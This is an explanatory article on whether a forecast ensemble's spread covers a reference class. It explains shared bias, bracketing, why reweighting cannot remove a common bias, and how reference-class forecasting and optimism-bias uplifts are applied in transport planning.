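# Checking whether an ensemble's spread covers the reference class

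## Ensembles, spread and reference classes

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasters, models, judges or benchmarks (standard tests) that someone consults on the same quantity. For example, a company asks a few engineers how long a project will take, a weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, or a researcher looks at an AI system's scores on several benchmarks to judge how capable it is. Combining the answers usually helps. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, regard it as well established that combinations do better, on average, than the forecasts that go into them. They trace the idea back to Francis Galton, who observed at an ox-judging competition in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses came remarkably close to the animal's weight. Much of the benefit comes from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. If all the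 members err in the same direction, few errors cancel, and the combined answer is wrong in that direction too.

Suppose five people forecast that a project will take 10, 12, 13, 15 and 16 months. Similar past projects had a median length of 24 months, so half took at least that long. Even the longest forecast is eight months below that median.

Suppose the five try to settle on one number by discussing only how much each opinion should count. The plain average is 13.2 months. Counting the most experienced person's answer of 16 twice raises it to 13.7, and dropping the lowest answer instead raises it to 14. Using only the most experienced person's answer gives 16. They can go no higher, because a weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to one always lies between the lowest and highest answers. No choice of weights can therefore give 24 months.

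Most of the statistical literature on weighting forecasts does not help here. The classic formula, from Bates and Granger in 1969, minimises the variance of the combined forecast's error. Wang and colleagues explain that the combined forecast is unbiased if the individual forecasts are unbiased, but that assumption is in doubt for the five forecasters.

### The terms, worked on the example

The *range* of an ensemble runs from its lowest to its highest point forecast, here from 10 to 16 months. *Spread* is the more general word for how far the members' forecasts differ from one another. We can measure it by the width of the range, which is six months, or by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is 4.56 (a standard deviation of about 2.1 months). The range depends on only two of the five forecasts and cannot shrink as more people join, while the variance uses every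 forecast. Neither measures error, since both the width and the variance would be the same if the five people had said 21, 23, 24, 26 and 27 months.

So far each person has given a single number. A fuller answer is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of finishing within a year, within two years, and so on. The *pooled distribution*, which statisticians call the linear pool, is the weighted average of the members' distributions, and it can reach well beyond the range of the point forecasts. Wang and colleagues show that its variance is the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their central estimates around the pooled mean. Suppose each of the five has a bell-shaped distribution around their point forecast, with a standard deviation of 5 months. Their own uncertainty then contributes 25 to the variance and their disagreement 4.56, so the pooled variance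 is 29.56 and the pooled standard deviation is about 5.4 months. Judging the uncertainty only by how far the five point forecasts differ would put it at about two months, less than half the pooled standard deviation. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that the same split into average uncertainty and disagreement holds for a wide family of measures of uncertainty.

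The past projects form the *reference class*, a set of past cases that someone judges similar to the current one. People can disagree about which projects belong in it. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class, or what value was typical there. For the five forecasters, the base rate can be given as a typical length of 24 months or as the 50% of projects that took 24 months or more.

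*Signed error* is forecast minus outcome, with the sign kept. If the project takes 24 months, the five signed errors are −14, −12, −11, −9 and −8, with an average of −10.8. If it takes 13 months, they are −3, −1, 0, +2 and +3, which nearly cancel. The most important difference here is whether the errors all fall on one side of zero or on both sides, and dropping the signs would hide it.

*Shared bias* is a systematic error in the same direction in all or nearly all of an ensemble's members. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, treat any estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a systematic error, which is the judge's own tendency to go too high or too low. They say that averaging across people tends to cancel both kinds of error. Systematic errors cancel only to the extent that some people lean high and others low, and under a shared bias few or none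 lean the other way. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, named a related condition bracketing, where estimates fall on both sides of the truth.

One project is not enough to show that the forecasters share a bias. If a fire destroys the workshop in month nine, all five forecasts will be too low, even if none of the forecasters tends to underestimate. Errors are systematic if they lean the same way over many projects. So before the project ends, the gap of about 11 months between the forecasters' average and the past median is a reason to suspect a shared bias and a rough guess at its size, but not yet a measurement.

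A shared bias is also easy to mistake for too little spread. Weather forecasters commonly check an ensemble by comparing its variance with the squared error of its average, over many forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) warn in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that a bias in the mean inflates the squared error, making the ensemble look too narrow. If the five forecasts in our example were statistically interchangeable with the truth, the expected squared error of their average would be six fifths of their variance (computed with a divisor of four instead of five), or about 6.8. If the project takes 24 months, the actual squared error is about 117. Suppose the same thing happened on many projects, and someone stretched the forecasts away from their average until the two figures agreed. The five forecasts would then run from about zero to about 25 months, but their average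 would still be 13.2. Adding 11 months to every forecast would have corrected the bias without changing the spread.

### Three meanings of "cover"

The claim that a set of forecasts "covered" a value can mean at least three things, and it can be true in one sense but false in another.

In the simplest sense, an ensemble covers a value if the value lies within the range of its point forecasts. The five forecasters cover 14 months but not 24. If the value is the true one, this is called *capture*.

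Surveys of experts often publish only a median for each group of respondents. "Cover" then tends to mean that the value lies between the lowest and highest group medians, which is a stricter test. Suppose the people who said 10, 12 and 13 months are engineers and the other two are managers. The group medians are 12 and 15.5 months, so outcomes of 11 and 16 months would both fall outside that range, even though two engineers were within a month of 11 and one manager said 16.

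In a 2022 tournament, 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), made predictions about threats to humanity and related technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those predictions with what happened. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median prediction was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, both well below the actual cost and therefore too optimistic. But we can't tell from the medians whether the full range of predictions covered the outcome, because they don't show whether any participant predicted $7.50 or more.

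The most lenient meaning of "covers" is usually that the pooled distribution gives the value a reasonable probability. Suppose the five forecasters put the chance that the project takes 24 months or longer at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The equally weighted pool gives 15%, which puts 24 months at the 85th percentile of the pooled distribution, inside its central 80% interval. The ensemble then covers 24 months in this sense, even though that value is eight months outside the range of the point forecasts. With the bell-shaped distributions from earlier, the pool has only about 2.3% of its probability beyond 24 months, so the value falls outside even the central 95% interval. The point forecasts are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires asking each forecaster for more than a single number.

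A value can also lie within the range of estimates but have almost no probability under the pooled distribution. This is true of 20 months if three people are confident of about 10 months and two are confident of about 30.

It is better to set a threshold for "reasonable" before checking the ensemble. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. An equal pool of the two groups would have given about 5%, which covers the outcome only if the threshold is no higher than that. An ensemble that meets the threshold may still be far from the base rate. The more generous pool gives the five forecasters' project a 15% chance of lasting 24 months or more, but half of the similar projects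 lasted that long.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave an explanation, still influential, for why five sensible people would all come out so far below the record. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report that they published as an article in 1979, they distinguished singular information, which concerns the particular case, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. Someone who takes the *inside view* (they wrote "internal approach") works from the parts of the plan, while someone who takes the *outside view* asks how long such projects usually last. The inside view tends to produce forecasts that are too short, because a plan stays on schedule only if nothing goes wrong, and people are bad at adding up many small chances of trouble. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance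 that at least one will happen. If all the members of an ensemble work from the same plan, they will all tend to leave out the same mishaps.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recounts being on a team in the 1970s that was writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, everyone privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. The book took eight years.

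The team collected its estimates confidentially, which is good practice because it keeps members from copying one another, but the estimates still leaned the same way. Fox knew the record of the other teams, yet his estimate was well within the range of the rest, and nobody used this distributional information until Kahneman asked. Close agreement may make matters worse. Kahneman and Tversky suspected, but had not tested, that the public trusts a conclusion more when three out of three experts support it than when ten out of twelve do.

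### Past cases now, the outcome later

People often confuse whether an ensemble covers the past cases with whether it covers the outcome. Anyone with the forecasts and a record of similar projects can check the past cases today, but checking the outcome has to wait until the project ends.

Whether an ensemble's range covers the reference class and whether it covers the outcome are separate questions. The five forecasters' range does not include the median of the reference class, but it would still include the outcome if their project had an unusual head start and finished in 14 months. Another ensemble might range from 10 to 40 months, easily covering the typical past project, and miss a project that takes 60. In the textbook case the range covered neither, though Kahneman warns that the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year figure in this one instance was "surely a fluke" and that the argument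 for the outside view has to rest on general grounds. Kahneman and Tversky claimed only that distributional information gives "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions".

An ensemble's range can cover only part of a reference class, whereas it either contains a single outcome or doesn't. Suppose the reference class contains 20 projects, two of which finished within 16 months. The five forecasters' range then covers at most the fastest tenth of the class. Their forecasts could still be right, but they imply that the project will be among the quickest of its kind, which the forecasters may not have noticed. It is reasonable to ask what they know about the project that would justify this. In the textbook case, Kahneman asked how the team compared with the others, and Fox rated it slightly below average.

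## Why new weights cannot remove a shared bias

Suppose the five forecasters have no inside knowledge that would justify their optimism, and the project takes 24 months, like the typical project in the reference class. Their answers were 10, 12, 13, 15 and 16 months. As we saw, no ordinary weighting of these can go above 16 months, which is still 8 months short, so even someone who chose the weights after seeing the result could not reach 24.

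### The proof

If each member's weight is zero or more and the weights add up to one, the combined forecast stays between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. Every forecast is at most the highest one, H, so their weighted sum is at most H times the sum of the weights, which is H. By the same argument, the weighted sum is at least the lowest forecast.

Because the weights add up to one, the combined forecast's signed error is the weighted average of the members' signed errors, here −14, −12, −11, −9 and −8. These are all negative, so their weighted average is negative too. Better weights can move the combined forecast towards the least biased member's forecast but never past it. If all five members had the same bias, changing the weights would not affect it.

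A weighted average stays inside the range of the answers, whether the weights come from seniority, past accuracy or an algorithm. Medians and trimmed means (averages that leave out the most extreme answers) stay inside it too. The choice among these rules often makes little difference. In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022) compared the mean with the median in 15,455 forecasting contests from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The median was closer to the truth in 50.4% of the contests, and both rules missed by about 20% of the true value on average.

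Better weights can still reduce the variance of the error, but only by a limited amount. In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, Elliott (2011) considers forecasters whose errors have equal variances and no negative correlations, and rules out negative weights. The simple average then has an expected squared error at most 11% higher than the best possible weighting with three forecasters, and at most 25% higher with four. This calculation leaves out bias. These gains are also hard to get, because the best weights must be estimated from past data. In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) estimated weights for 6,648 groups of three economists from the same survey. The simple average did better than the estimated weights on new data in about half of the groups.

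### What averaging removes

To see how much averaging helps, split each member's signed error into two parts: the error of the group's average, and that member's distance from the average. For the person who said 10 months, the split is −14 = −10.8 − 3.2. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of the first part, the square of the second, and twice their product. Now average over all the members. Their distances from the average add up to zero, so the products cancel, and what remains is

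squared error of the average = members' average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The five forecasters' squared errors are 196, 144, 121, 81 and 64, which average 121.2, and the variance of their forecasts is 4.56. The squared error of the average forecast is 121.2 − 4.56 = 116.64, or 10.8 squared, so averaging removed less than 4% of the squared error. If the project had taken 13 months, the variance would still have been 4.56, but the forecasters' average squared error would have been only 4.6, and averaging would have removed 99% of it.

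This identity is known as the diversity prediction theorem. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari point out that it doesn't imply that a group can reduce its error by disagreeing more, because the two terms on the right cannot vary independently. Suppose the five people had said 7, 11, 13, 17 and 18 months. The average is still 13.2. The variance rises from 4.56 to 16.16, but the average squared error rises by the same amount, to 132.8, so the difference is still 116.64. In real forecasts, more disagreement may even go with more error. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found a weak positive correlation between the two in economists' forecasts of US nominal GDP, 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead.

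The identity describes one set of forecasts after the outcome is known. If we want to know in advance whether asking more people would help, we need the expected squared error. Suppose each member's error consists of the same bias, b, plus a fluctuation that averages zero over many projects and has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' fluctuations. The average of n members still has bias b. The variance of its fluctuation comes from n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by n², which simplifies to σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. The expected squared error under equal weights is then

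b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive an equivalent of the second term for forecasters whose errors average zero. If the errors don't average zero, b² has to be added.

The formula has three parts once we multiply out the bracket. The first, b², comes from the bias, which recurs on project after project. The second, σ²ρ, comes from shared luck, such as the workshop fire, which affects every forecast at once but could shift the errors in either direction next time. The third, σ²(1 − ρ)/n, comes from the members' individual errors and is the only part that depends on the number of members. The table uses a bias of −11 months, σ² = 12 and ρ = 0.5. With these values, forecasters would typically differ from one another about as much as our five do.

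| Forecasters | Shared bias | Shared luck | Individual errors | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 6 | 6 | 133 |
| 5 | 121 | 6 | 1.2 | 128.2 |
| 10 | 121 | 6 | 0.6 | 127.6 |
| 100 | 121 | 6 | 0.06 | 127.06 |

Going from one forecaster to a hundred removes 99% of the individual part of the expected squared error, but less than 5% of the total. The typical miss (the square root of the total) falls from 11.5 to 11.3 months. Without the shared bias, the same increase in forecasters would have cut the expected squared error roughly in half, from 12 to 6.06.

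Separating shared bias from shared luck takes a record of many projects. This is worth doing because we can correct for a bias in advance, but not for a chance event such as a fire.

### Bracketing

Larrick and Soll, in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, analyze the same problem using pairs of judges. If two estimates bracket the truth, their average has a smaller absolute error than the judges do on average. If both estimates fall on the same side of the truth, the two errors are equal. For example, if two judges forecast 10 and 12 months and the project takes 11, each is off by one month and their average is exactly right. If the project takes 24 months, they are off by 14 and 12 months, or 13 on average, and their average forecast of 11 is also off by 13. (Averaging still reduces squared error slightly, from 170 to 169, and the difference is the variance of the two forecasts.) The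 full panel of five misses by 10.8 months on average, and so does the average of their forecasts.

Larrick and Soll suspected that many people underrate averaging because they believe the average of two estimates is only as accurate as the average judge. This mistake was common in all three experiments in which people reasoned from summary figures, from specific cases and in the abstract. It became less common when people observed or assumed more bracketing. In the second experiment, making the bracketing easier to see also helped. In a fourth experiment, the researchers traced the mistake partly to faulty rules of inference and partly to difficulty in working through the possible cases.

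People who expect a panel's average to be no better than its average member are mistaken only because real judges' estimates sometimes fall on both sides of the truth. If the members always erred on the same side, this expectation would be correct, at least for absolute error.

Bracketing can greatly reduce error when it happens. Soll asks classes at Duke University how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. The answers range from $20 to $2,000 but average $70, and the correct answer is $69. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, one person's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35 and the average of three by $30. Soll advises looking for people with different information, training and approaches to the task, since they are more likely to err in different directions.

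Unfortunately, people may be less willing to trust a panel whose predictions differ. In ongoing research by Soll, Larrick and Bruce Mei, participants imagined owning a retail company and rated how much they would rely on a group of four consultants. Those who knew only the consultants' fields of expertise preferred a diverse group. Those who saw only the predictions were more willing to trust consultants who gave similar answers. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's suspicion that unanimous experts are especially persuasive, so people could trust a panel with a strong shared bias more than one whose predictions fall on both sides of the truth.

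### Economists on the same side of the truth

Elliott calls it an "often noted fact" that economic forecasters typically fail to bracket the actual value because they are all on one side of it, a pattern known as clustering. Elliott doesn't count how often this happens, but does measure the correlation between forecasters' errors, which is closely related. Among 1,229 pairs of economists who forecast US real GDP, only one had negatively correlated errors. Most of the correlations were strongly positive, and few were below 0.4.

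Much of this probably comes from shocks that nobody could have foreseen. Elliott and Liao tried to remove those shocks by comparing the forecasts with the predictions of a simple statistical model instead of with actual GDP. Every pair was still positively correlated. That suggests the economists draw on similar information, though it doesn't prove they make the same mistakes. If they all knew something useful that the simple model left out, they would all correctly depart from it in the same direction.

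Diebold and colleagues measured how much averaging helps when errors are this similar. They drew random groups of up to 20 economists from the survey, which began in 1968, and averaged each group's forecasts of growth and inflation. At the shortest horizon they studied, averaging five growth forecasts brought the expected squared error down to 84% of a single forecaster's, and averaging fifteen brought it to about 82%. Their estimates imply that even an unlimited number of similar economists would not get it below 80%. Inflation forecasts were more varied, so averaging helped more: the corresponding figures were 66%, 61% and 58%. They conclude that 5 to 10 representative forecasters provide most of the available gain. (The same kind of ceiling limits voting among language models, which a later section covers.)

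The floors of 80% and 58% are their estimates of ρ, which include any lasting bias as well as shared luck. This is because Diebold and colleagues assume that errors average zero and use the raw squared errors without first subtracting each forecaster's average error. With the numbers in the table above, the same calculation would give a floor of 127/133, or about 95%, even though the true ρ is 0.5. A high floor means that the errors have a lot in common, but we can't tell from it how much of that is correctable bias.

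Reia and Fontanari tried to test for bias more directly. For each survey, they simulated a crowd with the same size and variance as the real one, but with independent forecasts centred on the true value. In 85% of surveys, the economists' average was further from the truth than such a crowd's would plausibly be (at the 5% significance level). They take this as evidence that the economists were biased. But a recession that surprised everyone would also make real forecasters fail the test, because the simulated forecasts were independent as well as unbiased. The result does rule out the idea that economists' errors are mostly individual ones that cancel.

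Their other results also suggest this. The real average beat most of its members in only 67% of 8,650 forecasts, whereas the simulated averages did so almost every time. Clustering would help explain the difference. When every forecast is on the same side of the truth, the average beats only the members that are further from the truth than it is, three of the five in our example.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari offer a less convincing argument against the idea that individual errors cancel. They reason that if errors did cancel, the average should be less accurate when the forecasts are more lopsided, with a long tail on one side. They found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.03). But lopsidedness has little to do with where the centre of the forecasts lies. Our five forecasts are almost symmetrical around 13.2 months, and all are at least eight months too low.

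If the members all lean one way, adding people of a different kind may help, because they can extend the ensemble's range, which reweighting can't do. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) gives a possible example. American households predicted the surge in inflation of 2021 and 2022, while central bankers and other experts played down the possibility. A panel of experts that included some households would have had a better chance of bracketing the outcome. We can't tell from one episode whether the households understood something the experts missed or simply tend to expect higher inflation.

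### Exceptions to the claim

The proof assumes that the weights are non-negative and add up to one, and that nothing is added to the weighted average. Without those conditions, the combined forecast can fall outside the range.

Adding a constant is the most direct way to remove a shared bias. For forecasters who share the same bias, Elliott writes the expected squared error as the square of the bias that remains after adding the constant, plus a variance that depends on the weights. The first term does not depend on the weights, and the right constant makes it zero. In our example the constant is 10.8 months. The five forecasts contain no information about how far they are from the truth, so the constant has to come from other information, for example a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts with an intercept, which the section on correction explains.

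Weights that don't add up to one can also produce a combined forecast of 24 months. Multiplying every forecast by 24/13.2, or about 1.82, is the same as giving each person a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.2. But Elliott and Liao show that if the forecasts are unbiased, such weights introduce a bias. If the project was really going to take 13.2 months, that bias would add a squared error of 116.64, exactly as much as the adjustment removes if the project takes 24 months.

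Negative weights can cancel a shared bias on one project. Weighting only the forecasts of 16 and 10 months by 7/3 and −4/3, which add up to one, gives (112 − 40)/3 = 24 months, the actual duration. The weighted errors cancel because the second forecast's error, −14, is 7/4 of the first one's, −8. They would not cancel on the next project unless the two errors kept the same ratio.

The standard formula of Bates and Granger can also give negative weights. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 month and another's 2 months, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula then gives weights of 4/3 and −1/3. These weights reduce the variance, but if both forecasters have a bias of −11 months, the combination has a bias of 4/3 × (−11) − 1/3 × (−11), which is still −11 months. So negative weights can remove a bias only when its size differs between members, and a combined forecast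 outside the members' range is not necessarily less biased.

For a yes-or-no event, forecasts strictly between 0 and 1 always fall on the same side of the outcome, so a single miss in the same direction is no evidence of a shared bias. Suppose three people give a 60%, 70% and 80% chance that a project will finish on time. The outcome counts as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so the forecasts will either all be too low or all be too high. Superforecasters and domain experts both gave low probabilities to AI reaching gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that miss alone doesn't show that either group tends to underestimate AI.

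For such events, we have to judge bracketing on frequencies. Suppose the three people give the same three probabilities for each of 100 projects. If 72 projects finish on time, the forecasts bracket the observed frequency of 72%. If 90 do, all three forecasts are too low, and no weighted average of them can reach 90%. Extremizing, which pushes a combined probability closer to 0 or 1, could reach it and is one of the corrections discussed later.

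Finally, new weights can help when the members give full probability distributions, because the weights affect how much probability the pool puts beyond the range of the point forecasts. In the earlier example, the equally weighted pool gave a 15% chance of the project taking 24 months or longer. Putting all the weight on the person who said 30% raises that to 30%, which is a better forecast if the project does take 24 months.

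But the proof also applies to these probabilities. For any event, the pooled probability lies between the members' lowest and highest probabilities, so no weighting can reach the 50% in the record of past projects. The mean of the pooled distribution also stays between the members' lowest and highest means, and its median between their lowest and highest medians. With the bell-shaped distributions from earlier, moving all the weight to the person who said 16 raises the chance of exceeding 24 months from about 2.3% to 5.5%, but the central forecast is still 16 months.

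## Choosing the reference class and turning it into a distribution

The five forecasters' reference class was already chosen, with a median of 24 months. In practice, someone has to choose the past cases, and different choices can give very different base rates. *Reference-class forecasting* is a procedure for choosing the cases and turning them into a distribution. It grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the outside view. Its best-known use is in British transport planning, where it became official guidance in 2004.

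### From past cases to a distribution

The first step in the procedure Flyvbjerg (2004) set out for the Department for Transport, in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, is to choose a class of past projects broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. Flyvbjerg had usable cost data on 268 projects and kept the 252 in Europe and North America: 172 roads, 46 railways, and 34 bridges and tunnels. Only three of the railways were British, so the rail class relies on the judgement that railway projects in France or Canada carry much the same risks as those in Britain.

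The next step is to divide each project's outcome by its estimate. For costs, that means the final cost divided by the budget at the time of the decision to build, both adjusted for inflation. A ratio of 1.4 is an overrun of 40%. With ratios, a £20 million project and a £2 billion project can belong to the same class.

The estimates must all come from the same stage of planning, because early ones can miss by much more. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects revised the British figures in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). It found that 80% of rail projects overran by 60% or less when measured from the full business case, but by up to 121% when measured from the first outline of the project. The median overrun was 19% at both stages, so the difference was all in the upper part of the distribution.

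Sorting the ratios from lowest to highest then gives the distribution. In Flyvbjerg's rail class, 40% of projects overran by at most 33%, and 80% by at most 57%. Planners can also start from the risk of an overrun they will accept and find the *uplift*, the percentage they must add to the budget to keep the risk at that level. For rail, Flyvbjerg recommended uplifts of 40% for a 50% risk, 57% for a 20% risk and 68% for a 10% risk.

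The last step is to place the new project in the distribution. If nothing distinguishes it from the other projects, planners can use the distribution unchanged.

### One rail estimate at two levels of risk

Suppose planners estimate that a metro line will cost £300 million. If they accept a 50% risk of going over budget, they add 40% and ask for £420 million. If they accept only a 20% risk, they add 57% and ask for £471 million. The example is Flyvbjerg's, but the guidance mistakenly gives the second figure as £504 million, which is the result of a 68% uplift. His article on the method, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), repeats the error two years later.

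The same article describes the first recorded use of the uplifts, in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism. Ove Arup, the engineering firm reviewing the plan, applied the official uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million at a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million at a 20% risk. An allowance of 25% would have been enough for at most 40% of the past rail projects. Arup thought even its own figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at final approval and the tram was at an earlier stage.

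The £471 million for the metro line is a budget with a safety margin. A forecast of the likely cost should come from the middle of the distribution, which could mean the median or the mean. Flyvbjerg recommends that investors with many projects use the median, the uplift that leaves a 50% chance of an overrun, since savings on some projects can pay for overruns on others. That works only if the median and the mean are about the same, but cost overruns usually have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. In the 2020 data, rail projects had a median overrun of 19% and a mean of 30%, even after the consultancy left out the most extreme 5% at each end. A government that built 100 lines estimated at £300 million each, and added 19% to each budget, would set aside £35.7 billion but should expect to spend about £39 billion. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer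 Review Optimism Bias Research*, therefore advised the department to use the mean in economic appraisals. The gap is even wider for IT projects, which had a median overrun of zero and a mean of 42%.

### Placing an unusual case

Planners often believe their project is better than the rest of its class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, a 2013 paper, describes a version of the procedure with extra steps to account for this belief. The decision maker first guesses where the project falls in the distribution, then moves the guess back towards the class average, because intuitive guesses tend to be too optimistic. The less reliable such guesses are, the larger the correction should be.

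If guesses vary about as much as outcomes do, the corrected forecast keeps a fraction of the guess's distance from the class average, equal to the correlation between past guesses and outcomes. Suppose the class average is also 24 months, the guess is the five forecasters' average of 13.2 months, and the correlation is 0.3. The corrected forecast is then 24 − 0.3 × 10.8, or about 20.8 months. A correlation of zero would give 24 months, and a perfect correlation would leave the guess at 13.2.

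This calculation treats the whole gap of 10.8 months as information about the project. If the same five people forecast about 13 months for every project, the gap gives us no information about this one, and the best forecast is still 24 months. We need a record of their past forecasts to find out whether they do.

Moving a project to a better place in the distribution can also bring back the optimism the method is meant to remove. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns of this and calls for objective evidence before any such adjustment. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only to managers who can show they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the past projects.

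### Classes of outcomes and classes of forecast errors

A reference class can record how past cases turned out or how far past forecasts missed. Seymour Fox described a class of outcomes when he recalled that similar textbook teams had taken seven to ten years, and nobody asked what those teams had predicted. The British uplifts come from a class of forecast errors, since each entry compares a final cost with an earlier estimate.

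A class of past outcomes and a class of past forecasting errors can give similar answers for a typical project and very different ones for an unusual project. Suppose the records of past projects include the original estimates, and the median project took 1.8 times as long as its team expected. Multiplying the five forecasters' 13.2 months by 1.8 gives about 23.8 months, almost the same as the median outcome of 24. Now suppose their next project is much smaller, and their forecasts average 5 months. The class of outcomes still gives 24 months, but the class of errors gives 9. Using the class of errors corrects for the forecasters' optimism while keeping what they know about the size of the job.

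A class of forecast errors also measures shared bias directly, because it shows whether a group's forecasts have erred in the same direction over many projects. But the past forecasts have to come from the same stage of planning, and from the same people or people who work in the same way. A class of outcomes needs no past forecasts, which is often a decisive advantage because many organisations don't keep them.

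Forecasters may also change their behaviour once they know that someone will adjust their numbers. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, mentions the worry that planners will become more optimistic. If they cut their estimates by 29%, a 40% uplift only brings the budget back to about the original estimate.

Selection can make unbiased estimates look biased. Suppose ten proposed projects would each cost £100 million. Five are estimated at £80 million and five at £120 million, so the estimates are right on average. If the government approves only the projects estimated at less than £100 million, every approved project will overrun by 25%. That figure is a good guide to what approved projects will cost, but it is not evidence that the estimators tend to guess too low, and adding 25% to all ten estimates would make them too high on average.

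Finally, the class may leave out the worst cases, such as the roughly 40% of textbook teams that never finished. Including those teams moves the median to the time by which five-sixths of the finishers were done, which is much closer to ten years. Cost records have a similar problem, since managers of badly run projects have reasons not to share their data. Flyvbjerg concluded that the 2004 uplifts were probably too low.

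### Does the method make forecasts more accurate?

Most published tests favour reference-class forecasting, though many of them are weak. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared it on real project data with two standard techniques: Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random durations and costs for each task, and earned value management, which updates the forecast as work proceeds. Reference-class forecasting did best for both cost and time. They tried four classes, from construction projects in general to similar projects by the same company, and the narrowest gave the most accurate cost forecasts.

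It is unclear how much data this result rests on. The 2020 update describes 56 construction projects, while *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes data from a single project. Better performance on one project would be much weaker evidence than better performance on 56. The method also did better on stability, but this was guaranteed because it makes one forecast at the start and never changes it.

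Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran a more convincing test on 420 building projects in Turkey, which Cantarelli and colleagues and the 2020 update both describe. The test used 75% of the projects to calculate the uplifts and the other 25% to check them, and the uplifts made forecasts more accurate. The method did best for estimates made before the design stage, while simple regression and a type of neural network did better afterwards. This makes sense because a detailed design contains information about the particular building that the class average ignores.

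Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, studied how the choice of class affects forecast accuracy. They asked 76 project managers which properties make projects similar, then built classes from 52 real projects using between one and six of the properties the managers ranked highest. In their preliminary results, matching on one property improved time forecasts by 2.24 percentage points on average and cost forecasts by 1.13. Matching on five improved them by 6.89 and 3.82 points. Adding a sixth made the gains slightly smaller. When the researchers also added an allowance for the variance of past errors, the forecasts became worse than the managers' originals, probably because the allowance overcorrected them. We should expect a budget with a large safety margin to do badly as a point forecast.

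The evidence from actual government use is harder to interpret. Park studied 107 major projects and found that the average British cost overrun fell from 38% before the government adopted the method to 5% afterwards. British projects also beat their target for finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects, planned without the method, fell 17% short. But the government had not kept the older records, so the 38% comes from an earlier Treasury review of many kinds of large public projects, while the 5% comes from 39 large projects. According to Flyvbjerg, the Treasury review often measured overruns from an earlier stage than the final decision to build, which tends to make them larger. Park tried to follow the review's approach when collecting the newer data, but the two sets of projects may still differ in other ways. Even if the whole improvement is real, it shows that budgets came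 closer to costs and doesn't show that the projects became cheaper.

*The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, by Themsen, argues by contrast that reference-class forecasting cannot remove bias, because people with their own aims produce every estimate, including the ones that use a reference class. The paper follows a Danish programme to replace railway signals, which had a budget of 23.6 billion kroner set with the method and failed to meet its objectives. The case shows how bias can return through planners' choices. But it is weak evidence of the method's average accuracy, since even with a perfect distribution, one project in five is expected to exceed a budget set at a 20% risk of overrun.

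A study by Fridgeirsson, which Cantarelli and colleagues also review, found no clear reason to adopt the method for transport projects in Iceland, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. If forecasters have no consistent bias, an uplift has little to correct. Love and colleagues attribute many overruns to complexity and honest error instead of optimism, but an uplift can work whatever the cause, provided future estimates fall short in the same way as past ones.

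Some evidence comes from outside construction. The 2020 update summarises a study by Chang and colleagues of 399 political forecasters. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved their accuracy, and the advice to use comparison classes and base rates contributed the most. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) reviews research on structured analogies, a related method in which experts list similar past cases, rate their similarity and report how each turned out. Across five comparisons, the method reduced forecast errors by an average of 48%.

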